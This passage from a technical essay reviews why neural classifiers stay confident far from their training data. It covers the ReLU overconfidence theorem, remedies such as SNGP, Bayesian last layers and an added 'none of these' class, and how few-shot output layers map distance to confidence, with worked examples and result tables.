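Whether the argument recommends low confidence for the brighter scans depends on what counts as the domain, which the 2022 paper does not define consistently. For a classifier of handwritten digits, it defines out-of-domain inputs as all images that contain no handwritten digit. A noisy digit is then inside the domain, so the formula does not change the classifier's confidence. But the training data may contain no noisy digits, in which case the premise that the classifier has learned the right probabilities throughout the domain fails. If the domain includes only inputs like those in the training data, the premise is more plausible, but inputs with harmless shifts fall outside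 it and the formula recommends a uniform prediction for them.

Yoon and Kim's method estimates how densely the training data fill the region around an input's features, converts the result to a number between 0 and 1, and multiplies the logits by it. If the region is at least as sparse as the sparsest region around any training example, the factor is 0, so all the logits become 0 and the prediction is uniform. The factor does not depend on whether the classifier is still accurate in that region.

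A defender can correctly reply that the hospital doesn't know in advance whether a new machine is harmless. But this only supports lowering confidence with distance by as much as accuracy falls, averaged over the shifts the classifier is likely to meet. If half of all new machines leave accuracy at 0.8 and the other half reduce it to 0.4, the calibrated confidence for a scan from a new machine is 0.6 before anyone has checked the scans. How much accuracy falls with distance is an empirical question, and the corruption results suggest that it does fall but stays well above chance.

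The defender might add that a confident mistake in medicine does more harm than an unnecessary referral. The hospital can allow for that by sending every scan with a confidence below 0.9 to a radiologist, so it doesn't need the classifier to report 0.5 when the chance of being right is 0.8.

### Which distance, and from which data

This argument takes the measure of distance for granted. Suppose a scan has 100 × 100 pixels with values between 0 and 1. Raising every pixel by 0.1 moves the scan a Euclidean distance of 10, while a lesion that changes 25 pixels by 0.8 moves it only 4. In pixel space, the harmless change in brightness is therefore 2.5 times as far from the original scan as the lesion, which could be a sign of a sixth condition.

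Liu and colleagues are aware of this, and their definition requires a metric that reflects meaningful differences. In their example, adding "not" barely changes a sentence on the surface but can reverse its meaning. They keep the network from stretching or compressing distances too much, which they prove gives a loose guarantee for meaningful distance as well. They also point to pretraining and data augmentation, which trains the network on altered copies of its examples, as ways to teach it which changes matter. A metric that put every harmless change close to the data would remove the objection from harmless shift, but building one requires knowing which changes are harmless, which is most of the original problem.

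Distance from the training data is more useful when measured between embeddings than between pixels, but it can still fail to identify unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues trained a network on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) and tested whether distance in its feature space could identify dogs. They used the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input is from the nearest class average, scaled by how much the training data vary in each direction. The AUROC was 0.537, barely above chance. The network hadn't learned the features that separate cats from dogs, because telling cats from airplanes and trucks doesn't require them.

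Even when an embedding contains the right features, the classifier's builder has to decide how much each should count. For networks trained on ImageNet, Li and colleagues restricted the distance to the directions that worked best for a particular outside dataset, which raised detection AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But directions chosen for one outside dataset made detection worse on others, so the best distance metric depends on inputs the builder hasn't seen.

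The 2022 paper contains a similar result, although Liu and colleagues don't present it as a problem for their argument. They applied the Mahalanobis distance and the relative Mahalanobis distance to the embeddings of the same SNGP network trained on CIFAR-10. The relative version subtracts the distance to a single distribution fitted to all the training data.

| Outside images | AUROC, Mahalanobis | AUROC, relative Mahalanobis |
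|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.742 | 0.899 |
| Textures | 0.985 | 0.938 |

The relative distance detects CIFAR-100 images much better and textures somewhat worse. Even for a fixed network and dataset, then, whether an input counts as "far from the data" depends on which distance is used.

In few-shot classification, one must also choose which data to measure distance from. If a classifier measures it from the base classes, every query from the novel classes could be far away and get low confidence, including those the classifier labels correctly. Snell and Zemel's prototypical networks labelled about half of the birds correctly after training on miniImageNet, so the 0.2 confidence of a uniform prediction over five classes would have been about 0.3 too low. The same problem arises for models tuned on base classes and tested on novel ones.

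Distance from the support set fits the task better, because the same photograph can be an ordinary query in one episode and an out-of-class input in the next, and only the support set differs between the two. But distance from the base classes is also useful. The same networks did much better when the base classes were other birds, so embeddings are probably less reliable far from the training data, and distances to the support set are computed from those embeddings. A few-shot classifier may need both distances, one to judge whether any of the five classes fits and the other to judge how much to trust that comparison.

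Liu and colleagues also start by assuming that the classifier has already learned the right label probabilities inside the domain, which a support set of twenty-five images can't guarantee.

### Falling back on a prior

A Bayesian argument can reach a similar conclusion without assuming an adversary. A Bayesian classifier starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the ways inputs could relate to labels. Its predictions change only for inputs that the data are informative about. For other inputs they stay at the prior, which gives each class a probability of 0.2 if it treats all five alike. This argument also justifies the formula's blend, including the 0.55 that the worst-case proof didn't establish.

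But a prior can give classes different probabilities. If 60% of a hospital's patients have one condition and 10% have each of the other four, a Bayesian might use those frequencies as the prediction for a scan when the classifier has no other information about it. If the frequencies hold for such scans, the average Brier loss is 0.60, compared with 0.80 for the uniform prediction. If they don't, the loss can reach 1.20. Episodes in few-shot tests have equal numbers of queries per class, so the Bayesian and worst-case predictions are both uniform there.

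The strength of the prior also affects confidence. Yoon and Kim discuss classifiers that count the evidence for each class, starting every count at 1. With three classes and one unit of evidence for the first, the probabilities are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. They consider 0.5 too low for an input that clearly belongs to the first class, so they remove the starting counts. Their method still gives a uniform prediction far from the data, but only because it shrinks the logits to zero there.

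The most important assumption is how far a training example's influence extends. In a Gaussian process, the kernel specifies how strongly the values at two inputs are related before any data are observed. With the common RBF kernel, the correlation at distance $d$ is $e^{-d^2/2}$, which is 0.61 at a distance of 1 and 0.01 at a distance of 3. Training examples therefore have almost no effect on predictions at distant inputs, which return to the prior. Liu and colleagues prove that their method approaches a uniform prediction for this reason, provided that the network preserves distances. Choosing such a kernel amounts to assuming that labels outside the domain could be anything. With a prior under which patterns continue over long distances, the classifier could remain confident there.

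The choice of kernel makes a large practical difference. *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (2021) compares Gaussian processes with kernels derived from several network designs. All of them fitted the training data well, but their uncertainty elsewhere varied widely and did not depend on where the data were. A companion paper, *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* (2021), uses training data shaped like two concentric rings, with no data in the centre or between the rings. The RBF kernel gave high uncertainty in both empty regions, but Bayesian versions of ReLU networks, a common type of neural network, did not.

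## Why neural networks stay confident far from their data

Ordinary ReLU networks have a worse problem far from their training data than the Bayesian networks in the ring experiment. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a ReLU network's confidence approaches 1 as an input moves away from the origin in almost any direction. Many few-shot image classifiers use pretrained ReLU networks. The theorem applies to them whenever the final layer is linear, as it is when a method trains a new final layer on the support set.

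### The theorem for ReLU networks

A ReLU network alternates between linear layers, which multiply their input by a weight matrix and add constants, and the function $\max(0, z)$, which acts on each number separately. A unit with a positive input is on and outputs that input unchanged. Otherwise it is off and outputs 0. As long as no unit switches on or off, the network computes a single affine function (a linear function plus a constant). A network with $m$ hidden units has at most $2^m$ on-off patterns, so the input space splits into finitely many regions with one affine function each. Every region is an intersection of half-spaces and therefore convex. Convolutions, skip connections and pooling preserve this structure.

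Now multiply an input $x$ by a growing factor $t$. The points $tx$ trace a ray from the origin. A straight line can't leave a convex region and come back, so the ray crosses each region at most once, and from some $t$ onwards it stays in the same region for good. There the logit of class $j$ is

$$z_j(tx) = t\,(v_j \cdot x) + a_j,$$

where $v_j$ and $a_j$ are fixed. Let $k$ be the class with the steepest slope $v_k \cdot x$. Its lead over any other class $j$ is

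$$z_k(tx) - z_j(tx) = t\,(v_k - v_j)\cdot x + (a_k - a_j),$$

which grows without limit. The confidence is

$$p_k = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \neq k} e^{-(z_k - z_j)}},$$

so it tends to 1 as every term in the sum tends to 0.

The proof requires each class to have a different vector $v$ within a region. Hein and colleagues call this a very weak condition, because a normally trained network would rarely violate it unless its output were constant. Two slopes can still be equal in particular directions, so the theorem covers almost every direction, not all.

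The argument does not use the training data. The predicted class depends on the slopes in an outermost region, which may contain no training examples.

Suppose the top class in a 5-way task has a logit lead of $t$ over the other four classes, which are tied. As $t$ grows, the confidence rises from 0.65 at $t = 2$ to 0.97 at $t = 5$ and 0.9998 at $t = 10$.

### Why a fixed temperature can't prevent it

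Dividing every logit by a temperature $T$ also divides the lead by $T$, but the lead still grows without limit. In the example, a temperature of 10 makes the confidence reach 0.9998 at $t = 100$ instead of $t = 10$. It also cuts the confidence at $t = 2$ from 0.65 to 0.23, barely above the floor of 0.2, so a temperature high enough to lower confidence far from the data makes the confidence useless near it. Hein and colleagues point out that rejecting low-confidence inputs doesn't help either, because inputs far from the data get high confidence.

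To keep confidence low along the whole ray, the temperature would have to depend on the input and grow with $t$ at least as fast as the lead does. Several of the repairs described below work this way, although their inventors arrived at them through different reasoning.

Averaging the predictions of several networks is another common remedy for overconfidence. Far from the data along a ray, each network is almost certain of one class, so the average confidence approaches the share of networks that favour the most popular class. If all the networks agree, it approaches 1. In two-dimensional tests by Liu and colleagues, an ensemble of ten networks was uncertain near the decision boundary but remained confident about inputs far from the data.

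### Radial basis functions behave differently

A radial basis function (RBF) network computes its logits by placing a bump on each of the $n$ training examples and adding up the bumps with a different set of weights for each class:

$$z_k(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_{ki}\, e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_i \rVert^2}.$$

Far from all the examples, every bump is close to 0, so all the logits are close to 0 and the softmax gives each class a probability of about $1/N$.

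Hein and colleagues worked out how far is far enough. Let $r$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest training example, and let $A$ be the largest value of $\sum_i |w_{ji} - w_{ki}|$ over all pairs of classes. Two logits can't differ by more than $A e^{-\gamma r^2}$. It follows that every class probability lies within $\varepsilon$ of $1/N$ if

$$r^2 \geq \frac{1}{\gamma}\log\!\left(\frac{A}{\log(1 + N\varepsilon)}\right).$$

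With five classes, $A = 10$ and $\gamma = 1$, a distance of 2.31 is enough to put every probability between 0.19 and 0.21. The proof works for any finite weights, however the network was trained.

So the overconfidence comes from the architecture, and choosing another one removes it. But Liu and colleagues note that RBF networks are difficult to optimise and to scale to many classes, and they replaced the RBF layer in one of their comparison methods for that reason.

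### Tests on noise and unfamiliar images

Hein and colleagues trained networks on four image datasets and measured their mean confidence on images from outside each dataset. They also tried two training methods intended to lower this confidence. One of them, confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), fills half of every training batch with noise images and pushes the network's confidence on them towards $1/N$ for $N$ classes. Half of the noise images are training images with their pixels shuffled, and the rest are random values. CEDA then blurs all the noise images and adjusts their contrast.

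Adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET) goes further. Around each noise image $z$, it searches for the image $u$ on which the network is most confident, and lowers the confidence there. The loss is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log p(y_i \mid x_i) \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_z\Bigl[\max_{\lVert u - z\rVert_\infty \leq 0.3}\; \max_k\, \log p(k \mid u)\Bigr],$$

where no pixel value of $u$ may differ from that of $z$ by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same kind of search, with five times as many steps, provides the "adversarial noise" for testing. These are the mean confidences of the networks trained on CIFAR-10, where SVHN is the set of photographed house numbers:

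| Test images | Standard training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| SVHN | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Adversarial noise | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |

ACET did this without harming accuracy, with a test error of 8.44% against 8.87% for standard training. But it didn't improve detection of CIFAR-100 images, which have much the same structure as those of CIFAR-10. The AUROC was 0.856 with standard training and 0.852 with ACET. Similarly, in networks trained on handwritten digits, ACET lowered confidence on pictures of clothing from 0.654 to 0.239, but on handwritten letters only from 0.821 to 0.752. A hospital scan that shows a sixth condition is more like the CIFAR-100 images and the handwritten letters, where ACET helped little.

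Hein and colleagues also tested the theorem directly. For each of 10,000 random noise images, they looked for the smallest multiplying factor that raised the network's confidence to 99.9%. For the CIFAR-10 network, the median factor was 8.1 with standard training and 45.3 with ACET. For the digit network it rose from 1.5 to about $3 \times 10^{15}$, and for the CIFAR-100 network it was 9.9 both times. ACET therefore pushed the overconfidence outwards by very different amounts and did not remove it from any of the networks.

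### Where the theorem stops applying

Multiplying a noise image by 8.1 pushes about 88% of its values above the maximum of 1, so the result is no longer a valid image. The theorem applies only to inputs that can grow without limit, so it doesn't apply directly to images, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge. They therefore repeated the test after clipping the scaled values to the valid range. The standard CIFAR-10 network still gave 99.9% of these images a confidence above 95%, compared with 3.4% for the ACET network. This shows that some valid images also produce overconfidence, but these images are mostly blank, and a hospital would not submit them.

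The theorem makes no prediction about ordinary photographs, so it doesn't explain why the CIFAR-10 network had a mean confidence of 0.764 on CIFAR-100. It also doesn't conflict with the more recent finding by Roschewitz and colleagues that large pretrained models are better calibrated under shift, which concerns real images at moderate distances.

*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) points out that the theorem doesn't apply to networks with layer normalisation. Layer normalisation rescales each input's activations using their own mean and spread, so the network isn't piecewise affine and its logits stay bounded. Transformers, the architecture behind language models and many recent image models, use layer normalisation. Batch normalisation, common in older image networks, keeps the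 logits bounded on the training set, but not necessarily on inputs far outside it.

Bounded logits can still produce very high confidence. In a 5-way task, a top logit 10 above each of the others gives a confidence of 0.9998. Layer normalisation also discards scale, so a vector of activations and a copy ten times as large produce the same output. This stops confidence from rising with the scale of those activations, but does not make it fall.

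### Feature collapse

A network can also be overconfident because of feature collapse, in which clearly different inputs receive nearly the same embedding. Suppose an input has two coordinates and the label depends only on the first. A network that ignores the second coordinate can still fit the training data perfectly, but it gives the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1000) identical embeddings. An output layer that measures distance between embeddings, such as an RBF layer, then has to give both inputs the same confidence, even if every training example had a second coordinate near 0.

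Training on class labels does nothing to discourage a network from ignoring information that wouldn't have improved its predictions. Li and colleagues' 2025 experiment with dogs seems to be an example.

Liu and colleagues showed this effect on two crescent-shaped clusters of points. They gave a 12-layer network a Gaussian process as its output layer, which should make confidence fall with distance from the training data. The network's uncertainty still depended strongly on distance from the decision boundary. They attribute this to the hidden layers, which could discard information that wasn't needed for classification.

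### SNGP

Liu and colleagues' method, the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), combines a distance-aware output layer with a restriction on the hidden layers.

The restriction exploits the design of residual networks, in which each block adds a correction $g(x)$ to its input $x$. Suppose the corrections for two inputs never differ by more than a fraction $c$ of the distance between those inputs, with $c$ below 1. A block can then shrink the distance by a factor of $1 - c$ at most and stretch it by $1 + c$ at most. If two inputs start at distance $d$, their distance after $L$ blocks lies between

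$$(1-c)^L\, d \quad \text{and} \quad (1+c)^L\, d.$$

Different inputs can therefore never have the same embedding. Spectral normalisation enforces the limit during training. At every step it estimates the largest factor by which each weight matrix can stretch a vector, and scales the matrix down if that factor is too large.

This rules out complete collapse, but with $c = 0.5$ and 12 blocks, distances can still shrink about 4,000-fold or grow about 130-fold. The proof also assumes that the embedding has as many dimensions as the input, but image networks usually have fewer dimensions in the embedding. Liu and colleagues call strict preservation of distance impossible in practice and "likely undesirable", because a very tight limit would leave the network unable to do much more than copy its input. They use validation data to choose the limit.

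The output layer approximates a Gaussian process with an RBF kernel. It passes the embedding through 1,024 fixed, random cosine functions and learns a weight for each. After training, a Laplace approximation turns the learned weights into a Gaussian distribution. It centres the distribution on the trained values and derives the spread from how sharply the loss curves around them. Each input $x$ then has average logits $m(x)$ and a variance $v(x)$, and the prediction is

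$$p(y \mid x) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{m(x)}{\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{\pi}{8}\,v(x)}}\right).$$

The denominator is a temperature that depends on the input. In a 5-way task where the top logit is 4 higher than each of the others, the confidence is 0.93 if the variance is 0 and 0.49 if it is 20. In an exact Gaussian process, the average logits also return to 0 far from the data. The cosine functions only approximate this because they keep oscillating. In a one-dimensional test, Liu and colleagues found small periodic ripples far from the training points.

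The experiments tested each component separately and averaged the results over ten training runs. The image networks were trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The text experiments used BERT, a transformer, on CLINC, a dataset of requests to a chatbot that offers 150 services. Requests for anything else served as the inputs from outside the training distribution.

| Network | ECE, corrupted CIFAR-100 | AUROC, CIFAR-10 against SVHN | ECE, CLINC | AUROC, CLINC |
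|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.258 | 0.946 | 0.024 | 0.897 |
| Spectral normalisation only | 0.268 | 0.945 | 0.037 | 0.922 |
| Gaussian process layer only | 0.059 | 0.964 | 0.075 | 0.941 |
| Both (SNGP) | 0.060 | 0.960 | 0.014 | 0.969 |

On images, the Gaussian process layer accounts for nearly all of the improvement. If feature collapse was a serious problem for these networks, spectral normalisation did little to reduce it. On text, the Gaussian process layer and spectral normalisation clearly work better together than either does alone. The standard BERT's AUROC also shows how much a network with layer normalisation can improve.

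Distance may explain less of the improvement in calibration than it seems to. The Gaussian process layer has an amplitude that scales the variance, and Liu and colleagues fit it on held-out data. They note that it works much like a temperature, but their comparison doesn't include a standard network with temperature scaling. The AUROC results are more informative about the role of distance, since the amplitude had little effect on detection. The gains on images were small, and smallest on the difficult comparison of CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, where the AUROC rose from 0.893 to 0.902.

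SNGP scaled to ImageNet, where it reduced the ECE on corrupted images from 0.103 to 0.045 with almost no loss of accuracy on clean ones. It is inconvenient for few-shot classification mainly because spectral normalisation is applied during training, so someone who downloads a trained network can't add it without training the network further.

### Uncertainty about the weights

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, left the trained network as it was and put a Gaussian distribution around its weights, using a Laplace approximation. For two classes, the confidence is then approximately $\sigma(|z(x)|)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ and

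$$z(x) = \frac{f(x)}{\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{\pi}{8}\,v(x)}}.$$

Here $f(x)$ is the trained network's logit and $v(x)$ is the variance of that logit under the distribution over weights. Far out on a ray, $f$ grows in proportion to $t$ and $v$ in proportion to $t^2$. The denominator depends on the square root of $v$, so it also grows in proportion to $t$. As a result, $z$ levels off and the confidence approaches a limit below 1.

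A distribution over the last layer's weights is enough for this. If $\mu$ is the vector of average weights in that layer and $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest variance of the weights in any direction, the limit is at most

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{\lVert \mu \rVert}{\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{8}\,\lambda_{\min}}}\right).$$

A bound below 1 can still be very close to 1. With $\lVert\mu\rVert = 2$, the bound is 0.96 if $\lambda_{\min} = 1$ and 0.99996 if $\lambda_{\min} = 0.1$.

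In practice the method worked well with two classes. Kristiadi and colleagues trained a network on the two CIFAR-10 classes that are hardest to tell apart, then tested it on 2,000 noise images multiplied by 100. Mean confidence was 98.9% for the standard network, 97.6% with temperature scaling and 50.6% with the distribution over the last layer, close to the 50% minimum possible with two classes. The test favoured the method because they had set the width of the prior partly by how uncertain it made the network on uniform noise.

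The method also lowered mean confidence on the real test images, from 96.3% to 76.4%. With two classes it leaves every predicted label unchanged, so accuracy stayed the same and at least one of these confidence figures must differ from it by at least about 10 percentage points. Kristiadi and colleagues themselves warn that a wide prior makes a network underconfident on familiar data.

The theorem covers only two classes, and the results with more classes were less consistent. On noise multiplied by 2,000, the distribution over the last layer lowered the confidence of the ten-class CIFAR-10 network from 98.7% to 17.4%. The confidence of the MNIST network, which was trained on handwritten digits, stayed at 99.9%. Its AUROC was only 0.096, so it was usually more confident about noise than about digits. A distribution over all the layers lowered its confidence on noise to 55.6%, still far above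 the 10% minimum for ten classes. The paper's conclusion that all the Bayesian methods perform well far from the data is hard to reconcile with the MNIST result.

The same researchers soon proposed a remedy in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020). Variance that grows like $t^2$ is just enough to stop the confidence from rising, so they add to each logit a random function with mean 0 and a variance that is negligible near the data but grows like $t^3$ far away. The denominator then grows faster than the logit, $z$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt{t}$, and the confidence tends to $1/N$ for any number of classes. The proof relies on approximations, including a linearised network, but in the experiments confidence settled at the uniform level on all four datasets, including MNIST.

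The function also works without retraining the network, but its basic form has little effect near the data. Kristiadi and colleagues therefore applied it to the hidden layers too, where an unfamiliar image may lie farther from the training examples than in pixel space. To test how well this detects unfamiliar images, they set a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images and measured the share of outside images it also accepted. Averaged over five outside datasets, that share fell from 29.8% to 24.2% for CIFAR-10 and from 69.5% to 63.0% for CIFAR-100.

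These figures come from a version tuned partly on noise images, which made ECE on familiar images slightly worse. Replacing the noise with small ImageNet pictures improved detection further but also worsened ECE further. A single setting per layer can't raise the variance for outside images without also raising it for training images close to them. The tuning also used 2,000 labelled validation images, eighty times the 25 in a 5-way 5-shot support set.

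### An added class that wins far away

Adding a "none of these" class, in its usual form, doesn't solve the problem. The theorem still applies because the new class's logit is affine on each region, like all the others, and any of the $N$ original classes can have a steeper slope.

Rashid and colleagues change how the extra logit grows. Let $G(x)$ be the embedding and $G(x)^2$ the same vector with each entry squared. The ordinary logits are weighted sums of the entries of $G(x)$, and the new one is

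$$z_{N+1}(x) = w \cdot G(x)^2 + b,$$

with all the weights in $w$ positive. If the embedding grows in proportion to $t$, the ordinary logits do too, but the extra one grows like $t^2$ and eventually overtakes them. Rashid and colleagues prove that the confidence in an original class can't tend to 1 in any network of this form. For ReLU networks they prove more: in almost every direction, the probability of the extra class tends to 1. This is a different outcome from the uniform prediction, and a more useful one for an input that belongs to none of the classes.

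The squared logit determines what happens very far from the training data. Nearer the data, the extra class has to learn from examples, and Rashid and colleagues trained it on 300,000 outside images. They compared their method, PreLoad, with an ordinary extra class and with outlier exposure, which trains the network to predict uniformly on the same outside images. They also compared it with a method that fits a mixture of Gaussians to the embeddings and flags inputs in sparse regions. The table gives the percentage of outside images accepted at a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images. The far-away inputs are noise images multiplied by 10,000, and the real-data columns average over six sets of outside images, two of which are also noise.

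| Method | CIFAR-10, far away | CIFAR-10, realistic | CIFAR-100, realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100.0 | 51.1 | 77.2 |
| Outlier exposure | 100.0 | 11.7 | 60.2 |
| Ordinary added class | 20.0 | 5.7 | 27.5 |
| PreLoad | 0.0 | 6.0 | 25.9 |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.0 | 38.0 | 66.0 |

The ordinary added class averaged 20.0 ± 20.0 over five runs, which is what one complete failure and four perfect runs would produce. Squaring the embedding made the result reliable.

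How well a method detects inputs far from the training data is a poor guide to how well it detects realistic outside images. The Gaussian mixture detects the scaled noise perfectly but misses more than a third of the outside images for CIFAR-10. Outlier exposure misses far fewer of those images, even though it fails completely on the noise. PreLoad and the ordinary added class perform too similarly on realistic images to tell apart, so the advantage there comes from having an added class and outside images to train it on.

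An added class can also take probability away from the correct class on shifted inputs. A blurred photograph of a truck partly resembles the outside images, so the network may give "none of these" some of the probability that belongs to "truck". On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, ECE rose more with an ordinary added class than with any other method except standard training. PreLoad did better when Rashid and colleagues added it to a trained network and trained for ten more epochs, but outlier exposure, which has no extra class, was the best calibrated.

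## How few-shot classifiers turn distance into confidence

The ReLU theorem applies to few-shot classifiers with a linear output layer. Many few-shot output layers don't look linear, and they behave very differently when a query's embedding is far from the support set.

A one-dimensional example shows most of the differences between output layers. Two classes have prototypes at −1 and +1, and a query starts halfway between them and moves to the right. Any reasonable classifier assigns each class a probability of 0.5 at the start, then assigns a higher probability to the class at +1. Its confidence beyond +1 depends on the output layer.

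### Prototypical networks are linear classifiers

*Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* mainly uses the squared Euclidean distance, so the logit of class $k$ for an embedding $f$ is

$$-\lVert f - c_k \rVert^2 = -\lVert f \rVert^2 + 2\,c_k \cdot f - \lVert c_k \rVert^2.$$

The squared length of the query, $\lVert f \rVert^2$, contributes equally to every class's logit, so it cancels in the softmax. This leaves a linear classifier with weights $2c_k$ and constants $-\lVert c_k \rVert^2$. *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* points this out and suggests that linearity does not hurt accuracy, because the embedding network can provide all the non-linearity the task needs.

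For confidence, linearity is a problem. In the example, the gap between the two logits is

$$(x+1)^2 - (x-1)^2 = 4x,$$

so the probability of the nearer class is $\sigma(4x)$. That is 0.88 at $x = 0.5$ and above 0.9999 at $x = 3$, and it keeps rising towards 1. A classifier built entirely from distances is therefore most confident about the queries farthest from its examples.

The same paper also describes the method as treating the classes as round Gaussians with equal spread, which helps explain the result. At $x = 3$, the density of the nearer class is 0.018 of its peak, and the density of the other is about a ten-millionth of its peak. The query fits both classes poorly, but it fits one about 160,000 times better than the other, and the softmax depends only on that ratio. Kim and Hospedales (2021) write out the general case in *Gaussian Process Meta Few-shot Classifier Learning via Linear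 Discriminant Laplace Approximation*. If all the classes share a variance $s^2$, the weights are $\mu_k / s^2$, where $\mu_k$ is the mean of class $k$. The shared variance therefore acts as a fixed temperature, which can't stop the rise in confidence.

With more dimensions, confidence changes only when a query moves in a direction in which the prototypes differ. Five prototypes can differ in at most four dimensions, while the paper's miniImageNet network has a 1,600-dimensional embedding. If a sixth condition changes a scan's embedding only in the 1,596 dimensions perpendicular to those four, the classifier's confidence stays the same.

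Without the square, the gap between two logits is a difference between two distances, which can't exceed the distance between the prototypes. In the example, the gap is 2 for every $x$ above 1, so confidence stays at 0.88. The paper uses the squared distance partly because it is a Bregman divergence, and for these divergences the class mean is the best single representative of a class. But every Bregman divergence has a term that depends only on the query and cancels in the same way, so the whole family gives linear classifiers.

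The cancelled term is useful for detecting out-of-episode queries. Snell and Zemel's test flags a query if its highest logit is low. When logits are negative squared distances, the highest logit falls from −4 at $x = 3$ to −81 at $x = 10$, so the test is more likely to flag the farther query. In the linear form, the highest logit rises from 5 to 19. Both forms give identical probabilities, so an implementer could switch from the first to the second without noticing that the detector now ranks the two queries in the wrong order.

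Another way to use the cancelled term is to add a "none of these" class with a constant logit $b$ next to the negative squared distances. Adding $\lVert f \rVert^2$ to every logit changes no probability, but it makes the extra logit $\lVert f \rVert^2 + b$ and the others linear in $f$. The extra logit is then Rashid and colleagues' squared logit with all its weights equal to 1. With $b = -4$, "none of these" gets half the probability at $x = 3$ and nearly all of it at $x = 10$. A prototypical network therefore needs only one more number, $b$, to have an extra class that is the most likely one far from the prototypes, but the support set doesn't help in choosing $b$.

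### Radial basis functions in the logits

An RBF classifier can use the same two prototypes. With unit width and a weight of 3, its logits are

$$z_k(x) = 3\,e^{-(x - c_k)^2/2}.$$

The probability of the nearer class is 0.84 at $x = 0.5$, 0.60 at $x = 3$ and 0.50 at $x = 10$.

Both classifiers start from a bell-shaped function centered on each class prototype. The prototypical network divides each class's function value by the sum of the values for all classes, so a class's probability can be anywhere between 0 and 1 even when all the values are tiny. The RBF classifier exponentiates the values before dividing, so the classes get nearly equal probabilities when all the values are close to zero.

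The weight limits confidence everywhere, including near the support set. In this example, confidence peaks at 0.94, slightly beyond the prototype. A larger weight would raise the peak and move the point where confidence returns to 0.5 farther out. That point would move only slowly as the weight increased, because the bell curves fall off so fast.

### Cosine classifiers measure direction only

Many few-shot classifiers compare directions instead of distances. The logit of class $k$ is

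$$z_k = \tau \cos(f, w_k) = \tau\,\frac{f \cdot w_k}{\lVert f \rVert\,\lVert w_k \rVert},$$

where $w_k$ is a vector for the class and $\tau$ is a scale factor. Gidaris and Komodakis (2018), in *Dynamic Few-Shot Visual Learning without Forgetting*, adopted it for a reason unrelated to calibration. Their classifier handles base and novel classes together. It learns the base vectors in many small steps but generates each novel vector at once from a few examples, so the two kinds can have very different lengths. With ordinary dot products, that would make their logits hard to compare. The cosine removes the lengths.

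*A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification* (Chen et al., 2019) uses a simpler version called Baseline++. This method trains a network with a cosine classifier on the base classes, freezes the network, and fits new class vectors to the support set. CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images with text, also classifies by scaled cosines, with text embeddings as the class vectors.

Because cosines lie between −1 and 1, the scale factor sets a ceiling on confidence. Two logits can differ by at most $2\tau$, so with $N$ classes

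$$\text{confidence} \le \frac{1}{1 + (N-1)\,e^{-2\tau}}.$$

With $\tau = 1$ and five classes, confidence cannot exceed 0.65, even for a query that matches its class perfectly. Both papers therefore use a larger, learnable scale. Gidaris and Komodakis start it at 10, and Chen and colleagues learn a separate scale for each class.

At larger scales, the ceiling is too close to 1 to matter, and the scale has more effect on queries that match no class well. If a query has cosines of 0.30 and 0.25 with two classes, the probability of the first class is 0.62 at a scale of 10 and 0.99 at a scale of 100, which is about the scale CLIP uses. Cosines of 0.95 and 0.90 would give the same probabilities, because here too the softmax depends only on the difference between the cosines. If each class has its own scale, the probabilities can differ even when the query fits both classes equally well. For example,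 cosines of 0.30 with both classes and scales of 10 and 12 give probabilities of 0.35 and 0.65.

Making an embedding ten times as long has no effect on a cosine classifier. Moving it in a new direction does, because it turns away from all the class vectors. In three dimensions, let the two class vectors, which also serve as prototypes, be (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). A query starts at the first and moves along the third axis, to (1, 0, $t$). The probability of the first class is:

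| $t$ | Prototypical network | RBF, weight 3 | Cosine, scale 10 | Cosine, scale 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.87 | > 0.9999 | > 0.9999 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.999 | > 0.9999 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.96 | > 0.9999 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.73 | > 0.9999 |
| 100 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.73 |

The cosine classifier's confidence does fall with distance in this direction, but with a scale of 100 it falls too late to be useful. At $t = 10$ the query is already almost perpendicular to both class vectors, with a cosine of 0.1 to the nearer one.

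A network that ends in a ReLU produces no negative features, so an embedding is perpendicular to a class vector built from such features only if the two share no active features. Gidaris and Komodakis removed the last ReLU because doing so improved accuracy on novel classes. This allows features of both signs, which also makes it easier for the embeddings of unfamiliar images to point away from every class vector.

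### Gaussian classes with unequal spread

Prototypical networks treat all the classes as equally spread out. Some conditions vary more than others from patient to patient, so a natural extension gives each class its own covariance $\Sigma_k$. Quadratic discriminant analysis (QDA), a classical method, does this. Up to a shared constant, the logit is

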